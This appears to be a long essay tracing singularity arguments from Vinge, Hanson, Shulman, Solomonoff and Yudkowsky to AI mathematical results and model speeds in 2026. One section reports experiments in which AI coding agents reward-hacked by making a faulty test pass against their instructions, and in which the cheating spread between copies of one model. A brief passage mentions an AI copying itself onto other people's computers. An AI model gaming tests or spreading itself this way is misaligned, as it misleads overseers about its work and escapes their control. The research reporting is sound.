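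Vinge was used to people doubting that anyone could build a human-level machine, but these commentators mostly attacked his claim that superhuman minds would be as unknowable to us as we are to a goldfish. Hanson answered that a goldfish fails to understand us because it cannot think abstractly at all. A creature that can should be able to understand higher minds at least in a general way, if slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He still had an intuition that Hanson was wrong, but he had come to find a "level-headed" picture more plausible. In that picture, the self-aware part of a superhuman mind is no deeper than a person but has extraordinarily good intuition to draw on. Language models somewhat resemble this, since they can write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences while a vast network does the rest of the processing.

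In *Singularity*, a message to the mailing list, Hanson (1998) accepted Vinge's milder phrase, "qualitatively less understandable". But Vinge's view had not changed much. In a message that Hanson forwarded twelve days later, Vinge still expected a change about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human.

The other dispute with Hanson concerned speed. Vinge had argued that natural selection has to test each design in the real world, whereas people can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran these mental trials even faster would speed up progress again. Hanson read this as a claim that the rate of progress rises with processor speed, and doubted that it fitted the usual measures of economic growth. He argued that a one-time increase in thinking speed makes some kinds of production cheaper, so output jumps once, but that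 this doesn't make the economy grow faster afterwards. This is a good objection to a single increase, but it is weaker if the fast minds develop faster computers, because then the increases repeat.

The philosopher Max More accepted that weak superhumanity would follow easily from human-level AI, but he doubted that the strong kind would, because human scientists have always had human-level minds and have not yet made themselves fundamentally smarter. Vinge responded with a gloomier scenario, in which even human-level AI never arrives because large software projects keep failing. In this scenario, the best possible effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power, a rule he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Thompson and colleagues later found this pattern in chess. By 2003 Vinge considered the difficulty of organising powerful hardware to be the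 strongest argument against the Singularity.

Vinge also wrote that if engineers began to get results from powerful hardware by unpredictable, "biological" methods instead of conventional programming, the Singularity was probably on its way, and within ten or fifteen years the best way to describe the most powerful systems might be in animal terms. Deep learning, in which engineers train a neural network instead of writing its rules, took off in 2012.

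### The Unique Games proof

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results from one of its models, including a computer-checked proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. The conjecture concerns large sets of equations, each of which fixes the difference between two unknowns in clock arithmetic (modulo some number *p*). If all the equations can hold at once, finding a solution is easy, because a guess at one unknown forces the others. The conjecture states that if 99 percent can hold and *p* is large enough, finding values that satisfy even 1 percent is NP-hard. A fast method for doing so would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems that seem to have none.

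Proofs of this kind typically rely on an error-correcting code, which spreads a solution out so redundantly that a test can catch a bad one by checking very few places. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had been working towards a proof since about 2009. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes the texts that Moshkovitz, his wife, sent him after the release. She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test", and that its construction is recursive and unlike the standard codes.

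Extra thinking time does not seem to explain this. According to Aaronson (2026), OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems, solved roughly a tenth, and used about three hours of heavy computing on each one it solved. If it did a thousand times as much thinking per hour as a person, three hours would equal about a year and a half of full-time work, and specialists had together spent many times that on Unique Games. Three hours is an average, so this problem may have taken longer. Still, the model seems to have had some advantage besides speed. It may have had better ideas or benefited from having read far more of the literature than any one person.

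But human researchers were not far behind. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists rushed out a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof. Huxiu's Chinese account, *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), gives the details. Dor Minzer of MIT had worked on related problems for seven years. He and two doctoral students had proved a weaker statement, the 4-to-1 games conjecture, and they posted the 95-page proof three weeks before OpenAI's release. They too had invented a new code. Moshkovitz still suspected that there might be a proof that uses a more natural code.

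People could also follow the proof once they had it. It was so badly written that Moshkovitz found it impossible to read without AI help. But after studying it with Khot, Minzer and others, she could sum up the new idea by the end of October as "Hadamard with a noise test", after a code that specialists know well. In early November she gave a three-hour public lecture on it. No number of lectures would let a dog follow a human idea, so people's ability to follow the proof supports Hanson on the goldfish. It is weaker evidence that people would have found the idea themselves, which is harder than following it. AI proved another conjecture that autumn, one that Aaronson had helped to pose. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, thought it very likely that people would have proved it with some more years, in which case the AI's advantage was speed.

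The clearest sign of strong superhumanity would be a proof that computers verify but the best specialists still cannot understand after years of trying. Those specialists understood the Unique Games proof in about a month.

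## Robin Hanson and Carl Shulman, 1994 to 2010: minds that can be copied

Vinge imagined digital minds that were faster or smarter than people. A year after his talk, Hanson (1994) asked in *If Uploads Come First* what would happen if the first digital minds were no smarter than people but anyone could copy them. Hanson, who had spent nine years in AI research, thought that designing an intelligence from scratch might be one of the hardest tasks people ever face, in which case uploads could arrive first.

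### How copying pushes wages down

Hanson's example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. She doesn't mind whether there are more people like her in the world, and someone offers to pay for a copy of her. The argument then runs as follows:

1. A machine reads out the state of her brain model and writes it into another artificial brain. At that moment there are two identical minds, and from then on their experiences differ.
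2. The original keeps her job, her spouse and her possessions. The copy starts from scratch, but it already knows contract law and needs no childhood or training, so it costs only its hardware.
3. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living. That depends on whether its wages would cover some minimum standard of living.
4. If wages are comfortably above that minimum, the copy can even start life in debt. It borrows the price of its own hardware and repays the loan out of its earnings, so nobody has to give anything away.
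5. The same reasoning applies to the next copy and the one after that. Copying stops when the wage for contract law has fallen to the lowest she will accept.
6. Lawyers who want more than that lose their work. There are more contract lawyers than before, and a large share of them are copies of her.

In an ordinary labour market, one person who will work for very little hardly affects anyone else's pay, because that person can fill only one job. Copies of one upload can fill every job in the trade, so the wage depends on the least demanding capable worker. Hanson thought a few such uploads would be enough, provided there were too many of them to collude on pay. They would not need to know the trade beforehand. If the trade paid well enough to cover the cost of learning it, investors would lend money to copies that planned to learn.

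Wages would fall until either almost no capable upload thought a copy worth making at such low pay, or they barely covered the copy's running costs. Hanson expected this reluctance to give way. An upload who accepts lower pay makes more copies, each of which inherits her attitudes exactly, and lenders would seek out such people as the likeliest to repay. Such selection takes many generations among humans, but a generation of uploads lasts only as long as it takes to build more hardware. He did not expect copies to end up as poor as possible, though, because families that copied themselves recklessly would lose out in the long run to families that invested well.

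Hanson saw some limits. A large family of copies thinks alike, which is a handicap in creative trades, and people learn most jobs by working beside colleagues, which takes time however fast one thinks. He also noted briefly that a family might decide centrally how many copies to make, rather than let its copies compete, and so keep its prices up. The wage would then fall only to the point where some other family could undercut it.

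The argument doesn't need step 3 for today's AI systems, because nobody asks a language model whether its copy would find life worth living. The company that runs the model has reason to add copies as long as customers pay more than the copies cost to run.

### Poor copies, rich families

Suppose that running a copy costs $10 a day and that competition has pushed its pay down to $11. If a hundred million copies pooled their spare dollars, they would have $100 million a day, which is real power. If pay fell to $10, they would still do an enormous amount of work but have nothing left over.

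Much of the gain would go to other people. Hanson expected total wealth to rise while wages fell, with investors who had lent uploads the price of their hardware collecting a good part of it. People who never uploaded could stop working and still get richer if they owned shares in firms that made these loans, but people who owned nothing but their ability to work would lose. Hanson advised his readers to diversify their assets, and he advised politicians to tax uploads and copies instead of banning them. He admitted in a footnote that, counting each copy as a person, the tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich. Shulman and Bostrom later pointed out a harsher consequence, that a wage just high enough to keep a digital mind running may be too low to keep a human alive, or even to keep an obsolete digital mind running.

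Hanson thought there might not be many winners among the uploads either. If scanning a brain were expensive and copying the result were cheap, billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every job.

### What a family could do by deleting copies

Hanson had remarked that some families of copies might be very loyal, while others might fight constantly. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman, then a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, worked out what the loyal ones could do. He used "superorganism" for a group of related uploads whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Most of the economic advantages he described come from being able to delete copies without their objecting.

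The simplest advantage is that uploads could always work while rested. People work far better at some hours than at others, and not at all when asleep. A family of uploads could save its state regularly, find the moment when it was at its best, and start a fresh copy from that moment for each short task. It would then delete the copy and give its hardware to the next. If a person has four really good hours a day, a chain of copies would have twenty-four, so the same hardware would do six times as much good work. For a longer job, a copy could first learn what the job required, and the family could save that state as the new starting point. Shulman thought the method might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour or so.

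That gain comes only once, but Shulman expected more from experiments, because their results accumulate. A family of copies made from one upload could give thousands or millions of its members different kinds of schooling, test them all, keep the best as the template for the next generation and delete the rest. It could also alter the software to mimic the effects of drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most alterations would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. The family wouldn't need to understand the brain it inherited, because it could test a million changes and keep the good ones without knowing why they work. Copying can therefore provide some of the benefits expected from editability. Some improvements might work only on that particular brain, so rivals couldn't use them and the family would keep its lead.

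Both ideas resemble ordinary practice in AI today. Every new session with a chatbot starts from the same saved model, with no memory of earlier work, and developers routinely train many variants of a model and discard most of them. Shulman's paper mostly does not address whether this harms the copies, but he and Bostrom took up the question ten years later. They argued that if digital minds matter morally, vast numbers of them dying young, when they could have lived for a very long time, might be a serious deprivation.

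### The free-rider problem

The other large advantage is that a family might cooperate without having to police itself. The economist Mancur Olson explained in 1965 why ordinary groups have trouble doing this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* defines a free rider as someone who receives a benefit without contributing towards the cost of producing it.

Suppose a job costs whoever does it *c* and brings each of the *n* members of a group a benefit *b*, whether or not they helped. The group gains if *nb* is greater than *c*, but a self-interested member does the job only if *b* is greater than *c*. With a thousand members, a benefit of $1 each and a cost of $20, the group would gain $980, but the person who did the work would lose $19, so everyone waits for somebody else. According to Olson (2008), small groups can get around this collective action problem with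 selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a member has contributed. Large groups find it much harder, which is why companies and states spend a great deal on supervisors, auditors, contracts and courts.

If all thousand members want the same thing, each compares the whole $1,000 with the $20 and does the work without supervision. The gap between *b* and *nb* grows with the size of the group, so shared goals help most in large groups, where ordinary cooperation is weakest.

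Copying a mind does not by itself produce shared goals, however. A thousand copies of a selfish lawyer would have the same character, but each would want the best for itself, so they would face Olson's problem in full. The advantage requires a goal that means the same thing whoever holds it, such as proving a theorem or enriching a particular family.

Shulman gave several reasons why some uploads might have such goals. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, not being the same individual. On that view, a copy might not mind deletion much if a near-identical copy carried on. Hanson had already compared deletion to forgetting a party because one was too drunk. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teleporter that destroys the body and builds a duplicate elsewhere,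 and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Shulman conceded that the survey question concerns one's successor, not a copy living at the same time. But people also die for causes without holding any theory of identity. A soldier willing to die once for her country might be willing to do it a hundred million times if other copies could take up her projects.

He also argued that a selfish mind can have reason to become less selfish. Suppose that A is about to split into B and C and cares equally about both as her future selves. She will want B and C to care equally about each other, because that best serves her wishes. She therefore has every reason to train herself to care that way before she is copied. This works only if she can change her motives that deeply.

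A superorganism could also cooperate where no court can enforce an agreement. If it invented a better way of training uploads, it could avoid flooding the market with copies without needing a patent. Two states that distrusted each other could admit joint teams of inspectors to their territory and regularly reset the inspectors to an earlier saved state, so that they carried no secrets home. Shulman also warned that the threat of retaliation would hardly deter a superorganism. If a country could destroy its enemy with a first strike but would lose 90 percent of its own people to the retaliation, individuals who care about themselves would be appalled, while a superorganism could restore its losses from saved copies.

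### Objections from Hanson

Copies may not stay the same. Hanson suggested in 1994 that an upload with a million copies would try harder to be different from them, including in its values. Shulman proposed to prevent this by limiting each copy's life. If copies consent to be deleted after a short period of work, and fresh copies of the same tested state replace them, their values have little time to drift.

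Hanson disputed this in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. His strongest objection was that short-lived copies can't get much better at their jobs. Copies that stay at different tasks adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A family that keeps going back to a single version would have a worker who is decent at everything but worse at each job than a specialist. He also thought evolution had already pushed human loyalty about as far as it easily could, so making people more loyal would weaken some other trait, such as mental agility.

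Hanson also argued that property rights, contracts and trade already supply most of the gains. Before copying itself, an upload could agree to the terms of the copy's life, including that it ends when the copy can no longer pay for its hardware. Uploads would need property rights anyway, to protect them from other families, and extending those rights to dealings within a family would cost little. The argument is convincing for an economy with working courts, but much less so for war or treaties between hostile states, where nobody can enforce the contract.

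Hanson also denied that shared values guarantee good cooperation, since people who want the same thing can still fail badly at working together. He conceded only that copies trained for the same job would coordinate "a bit better".

Sotala shared the doubt about uploads but not about designed AI, because designers might leave out self-interest from the start. Shulman's January 2010 Oxford talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, had also extended the superorganism argument to intelligent programs in general.

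### Pooling what copies have learned

Hanson's point about merging is much weaker for artificial neural networks than for brains. In the lecture abstract *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023), a pioneer of neural networks, explains why. A brain, or an analog computer that imitates one, stores what it knows in the peculiarities of its own hardware. It can run on very little power, but its knowledge is lost when the hardware dies. Digital computers need far more energy and much more precise manufacturing, but the same network can run on thousands of them, and every connection in one copy does the same job as the matching connection in all the others.

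This makes a very efficient kind of learning possible. A thousand identical copies each read different text. Each copy works out how its connection strengths, or weights, should change in the light of what it has read. The copies then average the changes, and all of them apply the average:

new weights = old weights + (Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δₙ) / *n*

Here Δ₁ is the change that the first copy worked out, and so on. Afterwards the copies are identical again, and each has learned from all the text. If they average after every small step, the result is the same as if one network had read everything. People cannot do this, because no two brains have matching connections. A teacher has to put knowledge into words, and the pupil has to adjust until the answers are right. Hinton calls this process slow and painful.

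The University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture* reports that Hinton, in a 2025 lecture, put the advantage in sharing knowledge at "millions of times". A rough calculation shows where such numbers come from. Ordinary speech carries 39 bits a second, so a year of non-stop talk carries about 1.2 billion bits. A network with a hundred billion weights that shares just one bit about each of them passes on eighty times as much in a single round. Most of those bits are of little use to the other copies, so the raw count overstates the advantage, but the gap is real. It is a large part of why chatbots know so much more than any one person.

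The method works best while the copies remain similar. Copies that have specialised separately for a long time are harder to average, which is the problem Hanson raised about uploads. Most AI copies also stop pooling weights when training ends. A copy at work generally keeps its weights fixed and shares its findings as text, without the direct exchange of thoughts and skills that the Singularity Institute's 2002 list calls "agglomerativity".

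### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The largest public test of copied minds working together came in September 2026. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a system of AI agents settled a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The agents proved that when a fluid starts smoothly, under a smooth outside force, its speed can grow without limit in a finite time.

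OpenAI started the effort on September 1, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. It had some groups of agents try to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others try to prove that it doesn't. About 100 agents first solved a related problem, for a fluid without viscosity, in around 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents over from the other problems and showed them that solution. The group that found the Navier–Stokes proof had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once, and it finished about 88 hours after the first agents started.

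Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would total 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of uninterrupted work, but the actual total was lower because some agents joined during the run. OpenAI told reporters that the cost was in the "millions of dollars" (Axios, *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, 2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents produced across all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, an earlier OpenAI model. Navier–Stokes took about 130 billion of those tokens, which would cost $6.5 million at that price, or roughly $7 per agent-hour. The price of the internal model may be quite different. Still, this figure, which the agents had no say in, is the closest thing so far to the wage in Hanson's argument.

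The ability to copy minds clearly mattered here. No employer could recruit 10,000 able mathematicians in a few days, persuade half of them to pursue the answer that would turn out to be wrong, and move the others between problems at will. When a further-trained version of the model became available during the run, OpenAI switched its agents to it. Shulman and Bostrom had predicted that new versions of a mind would replace old ones at once in this way. A digital mind might also copy itself without an employer. Sotala once estimated that one no better at hacking than the best malware writers of 2012 could run 12,000 copies of itself on other people's computers.

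The evidence on goal coordination is thinner. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages, about three an hour for each agent, or one for every 48,000 tokens of output. They spent nearly all their effort working separately. People also did some of the coordinating: OpenAI's staff chose which problems to drop and used Codex, the company's coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* likewise describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians. No one ran the same effort with 1,000 agents or with a mixture of different models, so nobody knows how much the last 9,000 copies added or whether it helped that they were all alike.

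### How cheating spreads between copies

Controlled experiments have had less flattering results. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents at Harvard Business School. Most of the agents were copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy a test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the fault. An agent could also cheat by making the faulty test pass, for example by returning the wrong answer that the test required. This kind of cheating is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

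Agents working alone cheated 7 percent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that listed their teammates' submissions and whether the automatic check had accepted them. Among agents who saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work. Telling agents that the system accepts any code that passes the visible tests was enough to start the cheating. Of 68 lone agents who were told this, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who were not told it and saw an empty file.

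Catching the cheats did not stop other agents from cheating. Vaid had another copy of gpt-5.6-luna review the submissions, and it approved only 1 cheat out of 172. Yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat, nearly always with a "rejected" label, went on to cheat. Copies of the same model rejected the trick as reviewers and used it as workers, so identical weights did not guarantee identical behavior. Shulman worried that copies would diverge over a long stretch of different experiences, but here a single file was enough to make them diverge.

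The agents copied what the group seemed to approve of, and a group of copies can easily agree on the wrong thing. This isn't the free riding that Olson described, because the agents didn't leave the work to others. They had nothing to gain by shirking in Vaid's experiments, so the results don't show whether shared goals would remove Olson's problem.

One result supports Shulman's remedy of short lives. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then got a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70 percent of the time, even though the new file was empty. Agents whose first file had also been empty cheated 32 percent of the time. When a fresh copy took over with only the first agent's written notes, the gap shrank to 39 percent against 32. Restarting the copy got rid of most of the bad habit, but every fresh copy that reads the file with the cheat still encounters it.

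Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours and no label marked any work as accepted. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of cheats was 11 percent in the round after it began and 30 percent three rounds later. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44 percent of the time, and the rest 2 percent. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12 percent instead of 30. In smaller teams, a warning worked well only if it came before the system had accepted the cheat. When it came afterwards, 82 percent of agents cheated anyway. Vaid mentions a related case study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026), in which agents in a research swarm reported a cheat to the others but could not stop it.

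All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one bad test, and in most of the experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. Models also differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the study, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A firm that staffs a whole team with copies of one model gets that model's good and bad habits in every member, whereas the habits of a human team would usually be mixed. But the models may rank differently in other settings. Hu and colleagues (2026), whose study Vaid also discusses, found that the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from its teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

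## Eliezer Yudkowsky, 1996: faster researchers building faster computers

In November 1996 Yudkowsky, who was 17, asked what would happen if researchers were programs that sped up with every new generation of computers, and their job was to design the next generation. Faster computers would make each researcher think faster, while copying would only add more researchers. He made the argument on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for technology enthusiasts where Hanson also wrote.

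Hanson had suggested that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter minds would take longer to make each improvement. Yudkowsky (1996) replied in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110* that the machines would not have to get smarter, because "all you need is recursive Moore's Law". Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In the 1990s, processor speed was also increasing at roughly that rate.

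### Four years to infinity

Two days later, in *Sites: Staring Into The Singularity & Algernon's Law* (1996), Yudkowsky announced a web page that gave the argument at more length. It runs as follows, where subjective time means time as the researchers experience it:

1. Computing speed doubles every two years. The people responsible think at a constant speed, so it also doubles every two subjective years of their work.
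2. One day, computers run programs that do this research as well and as fast as people do.
3. These programs need two years to double computing speed, just as people would.
4. They then move to the new computers and think twice as fast. The next two subjective years take one calendar year, the two after that take six months, and so on.
5. The rounds last 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which adds up to four. Within four years, computing speed passes every finite level.

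The tenth doubling would take about a day and a half, and the twentieth about two minutes. The researchers themselves would notice nothing unusual, because the acceleration is only relative to people and things that stay slow. Finney (1996), another subscriber, pointed out that if everyone lived ten times as fast, progress would be ten times faster by the clock but no faster in subjective time.

At the end of that month Yudkowsky sent a short version to a stranger whom Fortune magazine had interviewed. *Nanotechnology: Just the beginning* (Yudkowsky, 1996) used a doubling time of eighteen months, so the rounds added up to three years. He put the brain at 10¹⁷ operations a second and the computers of the day at 10¹². Closing that gap would take about 17 doublings, or 25 years, and adding the final three years gave him a date of 2025.

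### Solomonoff's version

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had published a similar calculation eleven years earlier. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years and that the rate depends on how many computer scientists are working on it. If machines doubled the size of that community, the cost would halve every two years. He wrote this as two equations:

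d*c*/d*t* = *R* · *x*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *A* · *c*

*c* is the size of the research community, counting machines, and *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. At *R* = 1, a year's spending at the starting prices would buy as much research capacity as the whole human community has. *A* is about 0.17, which gives the four-year halving time when *c* is 1. The first equation describes money buying researchers, and the second describes researchers making computers cheaper. Each process speeds up the other, so *c* reaches infinity in a finite time, which is about four and a half years if *R* is 1, 11 years if it is 0.1 and 21 years if it is 0.01. Cutting the spending to a hundredth therefore makes the wait less than five times as long.

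Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that such a result usually means the equations no longer hold. He also wrote that costs had fallen so steadily only because engineers kept finding new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits. He still expected the research community to grow at least a hundredfold over the 11 years. In his example, that period would begin in about 2025, when he expected 10,000 machines with the power of a human brain to cost $100 million.

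Chalmers credits Solomonoff with the speed explosion, but Solomonoff's argument differs from Yudkowsky's. In Solomonoff's equations, the number of researchers grows while their thinking speed stays the same, whereas Yudkowsky keeps the number fixed and has them think faster. The difference matters when testing the arguments against history.

### Hanson's objections

On November 17 Hanson (1996) replied in two numbered sentences that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky needed a more detailed argument to show that computer power doubles every two subjective years.

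The first objection refutes Yudkowsky's date. The largest supercomputers reached 10¹⁷ operations a second by about 2018, somewhat ahead of his schedule, but no program of the time could do a chip designer's job. The objection weakens his argument less. As Kitchen (1996) noted in the same thread, the argument begins only once computers already match human researchers, and after that, extra speed is enough.

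The second objection is harder to answer, because the historical record can't settle it. Human brains have always run at the same speed, so a law that computer speed doubles every two calendar years fits the past as well as a law that it doubles every two subjective years. Yudkowsky made this point himself in *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008). He preferred the subjective version because progress comes from thinking and experimenting, not from the passage of calendar time.

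Kitchen thought the subjective version had a flaw. Chip designers already used computers to lay out and simulate new chips, so their effective intelligence had been rising all along, yet the rate of doubling had stayed roughly constant. He expected intelligent machines to shorten the doubling time but not to keep shortening it. Sullivan (1998) also expected exponential growth and saw no reason to expect an explosion.

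In 2008 Yudkowsky answered by imagining that Intel's engineers were given computers from ten years in the future, sealed so that they could not learn how the chips worked. He guessed that the next doubling would take seventeen months instead of eighteen, because the engineers' own thinking was the bottleneck. But if the engineers were uploads running on those chips, six doublings ahead, everything they did would go 64 times as fast, including their thinking. This seems right, and it weakens Kitchen's inference from the past.

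In September 1998, during the discussion of Vinge's essay, Hanson returned to the argument in a message called *Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*. He considered the argument the closest thing he had seen to a coherent case for explosive growth, but he thought history was evidence against it, because many more people worked on computer hardware than fifty years earlier and the doubling time had not shrunk in proportion. He asked whether anyone had figures.

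The figures Thorstad cites on chip research count against Yudkowsky's argument, since an eighteen-fold rise in effort between 1971 and 2014 did not shorten the doubling time. Under Solomonoff's equations, that rise should have cut the doubling time to about six weeks, so the history is strong evidence against his version.

Yudkowsky's version fares much better. An eighteen-fold rise over some 21 doublings means that each doubling needed about 14 percent more research than the last. If the fast researchers face the same trend, each round takes 1.14 times as much thought at twice the speed, so it lasts 57 percent as long as the round before. The rounds add up to about 4.7 years instead of four, so problems that get harder at this rate would hardly delay the explosion.

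This calculation assumes that each doubling of transistors doubles the speed of thought. Clock rates have stalled, so a mind would have to get faster by spreading its work over more parallel hardware. Yudkowsky assumed in 2008 that uploads could do this for a while. Leitl (1996) had already complained that the rate at which chips fetch data from memory was hardly rising, and that rate still limits how fast large AI models run.

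### Yudkowsky's own view of the argument

Yudkowsky never put much weight on the scenario. Even in the letter to the stranger, he called the arguments "totally implausible". He wrote that they were too optimistic because bacteria in a dish do not outweigh the world after four days of doubling, and too pessimistic because bacteria cannot think.

Yudkowsky (1998) told Hanson that the passage illustrated positive feedback and "does not describe a plausible situation". He said that nothing justified assuming that the doublings would go on forever, or that AIs would have exactly the abilities of human researchers. The scenario also left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and, above all, minds that were better and not just faster. He defended it as a "least-case argument" that showed how much would change even if speed were the only improvement.

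Hanson (1998) replied that a scenario can't serve as a lower bound if it is also too optimistic in some respects, and that Yudkowsky had not defended his against that charge. This was fair, because leaving out better minds makes the forecast too slow, ignoring limits on hardware makes it too fast, and nobody had shown which error was larger. Hanson also asked for a technical analysis of the timing. Yudkowsky (1998) refused to produce equations, because they would be a "statistical lie" that made rough guesses look more authoritative than they were.

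Yudkowsky wrote an equation for the scenario in 2008, again warning that it was unrealistic. If *y* is the subjective time that has passed and computing speed grows exponentially with it, then d*y*/d*t* = e^*y*, and *y* becomes infinite at a finite date. On his website, he now calls everything he dated 2002 or earlier "completely obsolete".

### A delay that does not shrink

The argument assumes that a round of research consists entirely of thought. In practice somebody has to make the chips. Suppose that each two-year round is a year and a half of thought followed by half a year of fabrication, and that faster researchers shorten only the thought. The rounds then go like this:

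| Round | Researchers' speed | Length if all of it is thought | Length with half a year of fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1× | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2 | 2× | 1 year | 1.25 years |
| 3 | 4× | 6 months | 10.5 months |
| 4 | 8× | 3 months | 8.25 months |
| 10 | 512× | 1.4 days | 6 months and 1 day |

The first *n* rounds take 0.5*n* + 3(1 − 1/2ⁿ) years. The second term never exceeds three years, but the first grows without limit, so speed never becomes infinite in finite time. The rate of doubling approaches two a year, however fast the researchers think. The modern version of Good's critical size led to the same limit. The reason resembles Amdahl's law, in which the part of a job that cannot speed up eventually limits the speed of the whole.

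Computers would be a thousand times faster after eight years and a million times faster after thirteen. At the old pace of one doubling every two years, a millionfold gain would take forty years. The delay makes growth exponential instead of explosive, but speed still doubles four times as often as before.

The limit holds only if some part of each round has a minimum length. If researchers could cut the fabrication time by 10 percent in every round, the delays, starting at half a year, would total only five years, and speed would again become infinite after eight years. Physical processes such as etching and depositing layers on silicon probably do have a minimum length, although it may be much shorter than today's times. Chalmers adds that the laws of physics rule out literally infinite speed in any case.

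Yudkowsky knew about this problem. In 2008 he assumed that robots would give the fast researchers equally fast hands and sensors, and wrote that if these were the scarce resource, the equation should use their rate of improvement instead. His 2013 report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (announced in *New report*, 2013) still treated the size of this bottleneck as an open question. A pause in ideas would matter much less than a pause in manufacturing. If a lack of ideas stalled chip progress for ten subjective years, researchers running at a thousand times human speed would get through it in under four calendar days.

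The researchers would also have a strong reason to get around the delay. In the tenth round, they would think for a year and a half of subjective time, then wait 256 subjective years for the chips. They could spend the wait improving their own software, which doesn't require a factory. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that software progress could be especially rapid for that reason.

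### How fast AI models run in 2026

Today's language models write much faster than people, though nowhere near a million times faster. In August 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol normally produced about 53 tokens a second, according to 机器之心's *一夜之间，GPT-5.6 Sol被OpenAI加速了14倍* (2026). *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) gives almost exactly the same speed for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* (2026) gives 78 tokens a second for a leading Chinese model. At 53 tokens a second, a model writes about 2,400 words a minute. An adult silently reads about 240 words a minute and types perhaps 50, so the model writes ten times as fast as people read and nearly fifty times as fast as they type.

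That month OpenAI also previewed an "Ultrafast" service, which runs the same model on Cerebras chips. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI* (Er, 2026) gives its speed as up to 750 tokens a second with no loss of quality, which is about 34,000 words a minute, or 140 times human reading speed. Each Cerebras chip is the size of a whole silicon wafer and keeps the model in its own memory, which avoids much of the bottleneck that Leitl complained about. The service made an existing mind up to fourteen times faster without otherwise changing it, and Yudkowsky's argument repeats this step.

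But writing speed overstates how fast the work gets done. At 53 tokens a second, writing the tokens that Epoch AI estimated GPT-5 needed for an hour of human software work would take between half an hour and five hours. At 750 tokens a second, it would take between two and 22 minutes. So the standard model is roughly as fast as a person on such a task, and its advantage comes mostly from running many copies. The best models are also not the fastest. In Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models*, Claude Fable 5.2 on its highest setting is among the most intelligent, while GPT-6 Luna on a low setting has the shortest time per task, 0.6 minutes.

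机器之心 reports that on GDPval, a test of professional tasks, the model finished 5.6 times as fast on the Ultrafast service, although it wrote up to fourteen times as fast. If it wrote fourteen times as fast throughout, writing had taken about 88 percent of the original time, and steps that did not speed up, such as waiting for tools to run, had taken 12 percent. Even instant writing would then make the work less than nine times as fast.

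### More code, few more releases

The losses are larger when people have to deal with the output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-sharing site. They compared developers who had adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from the same week a year earlier. The tools progressed from completing lines as the developer typed, to agents that write code alongside the developer, to agents that work alone.

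With all three kinds of tool, developers wrote 17.3 times as many lines of code. They made 180 percent more commits, which are saved bundles of related changes, and worked on 50 percent more projects, but finished only 30 percent more releases. More new apps appeared in four large app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them.

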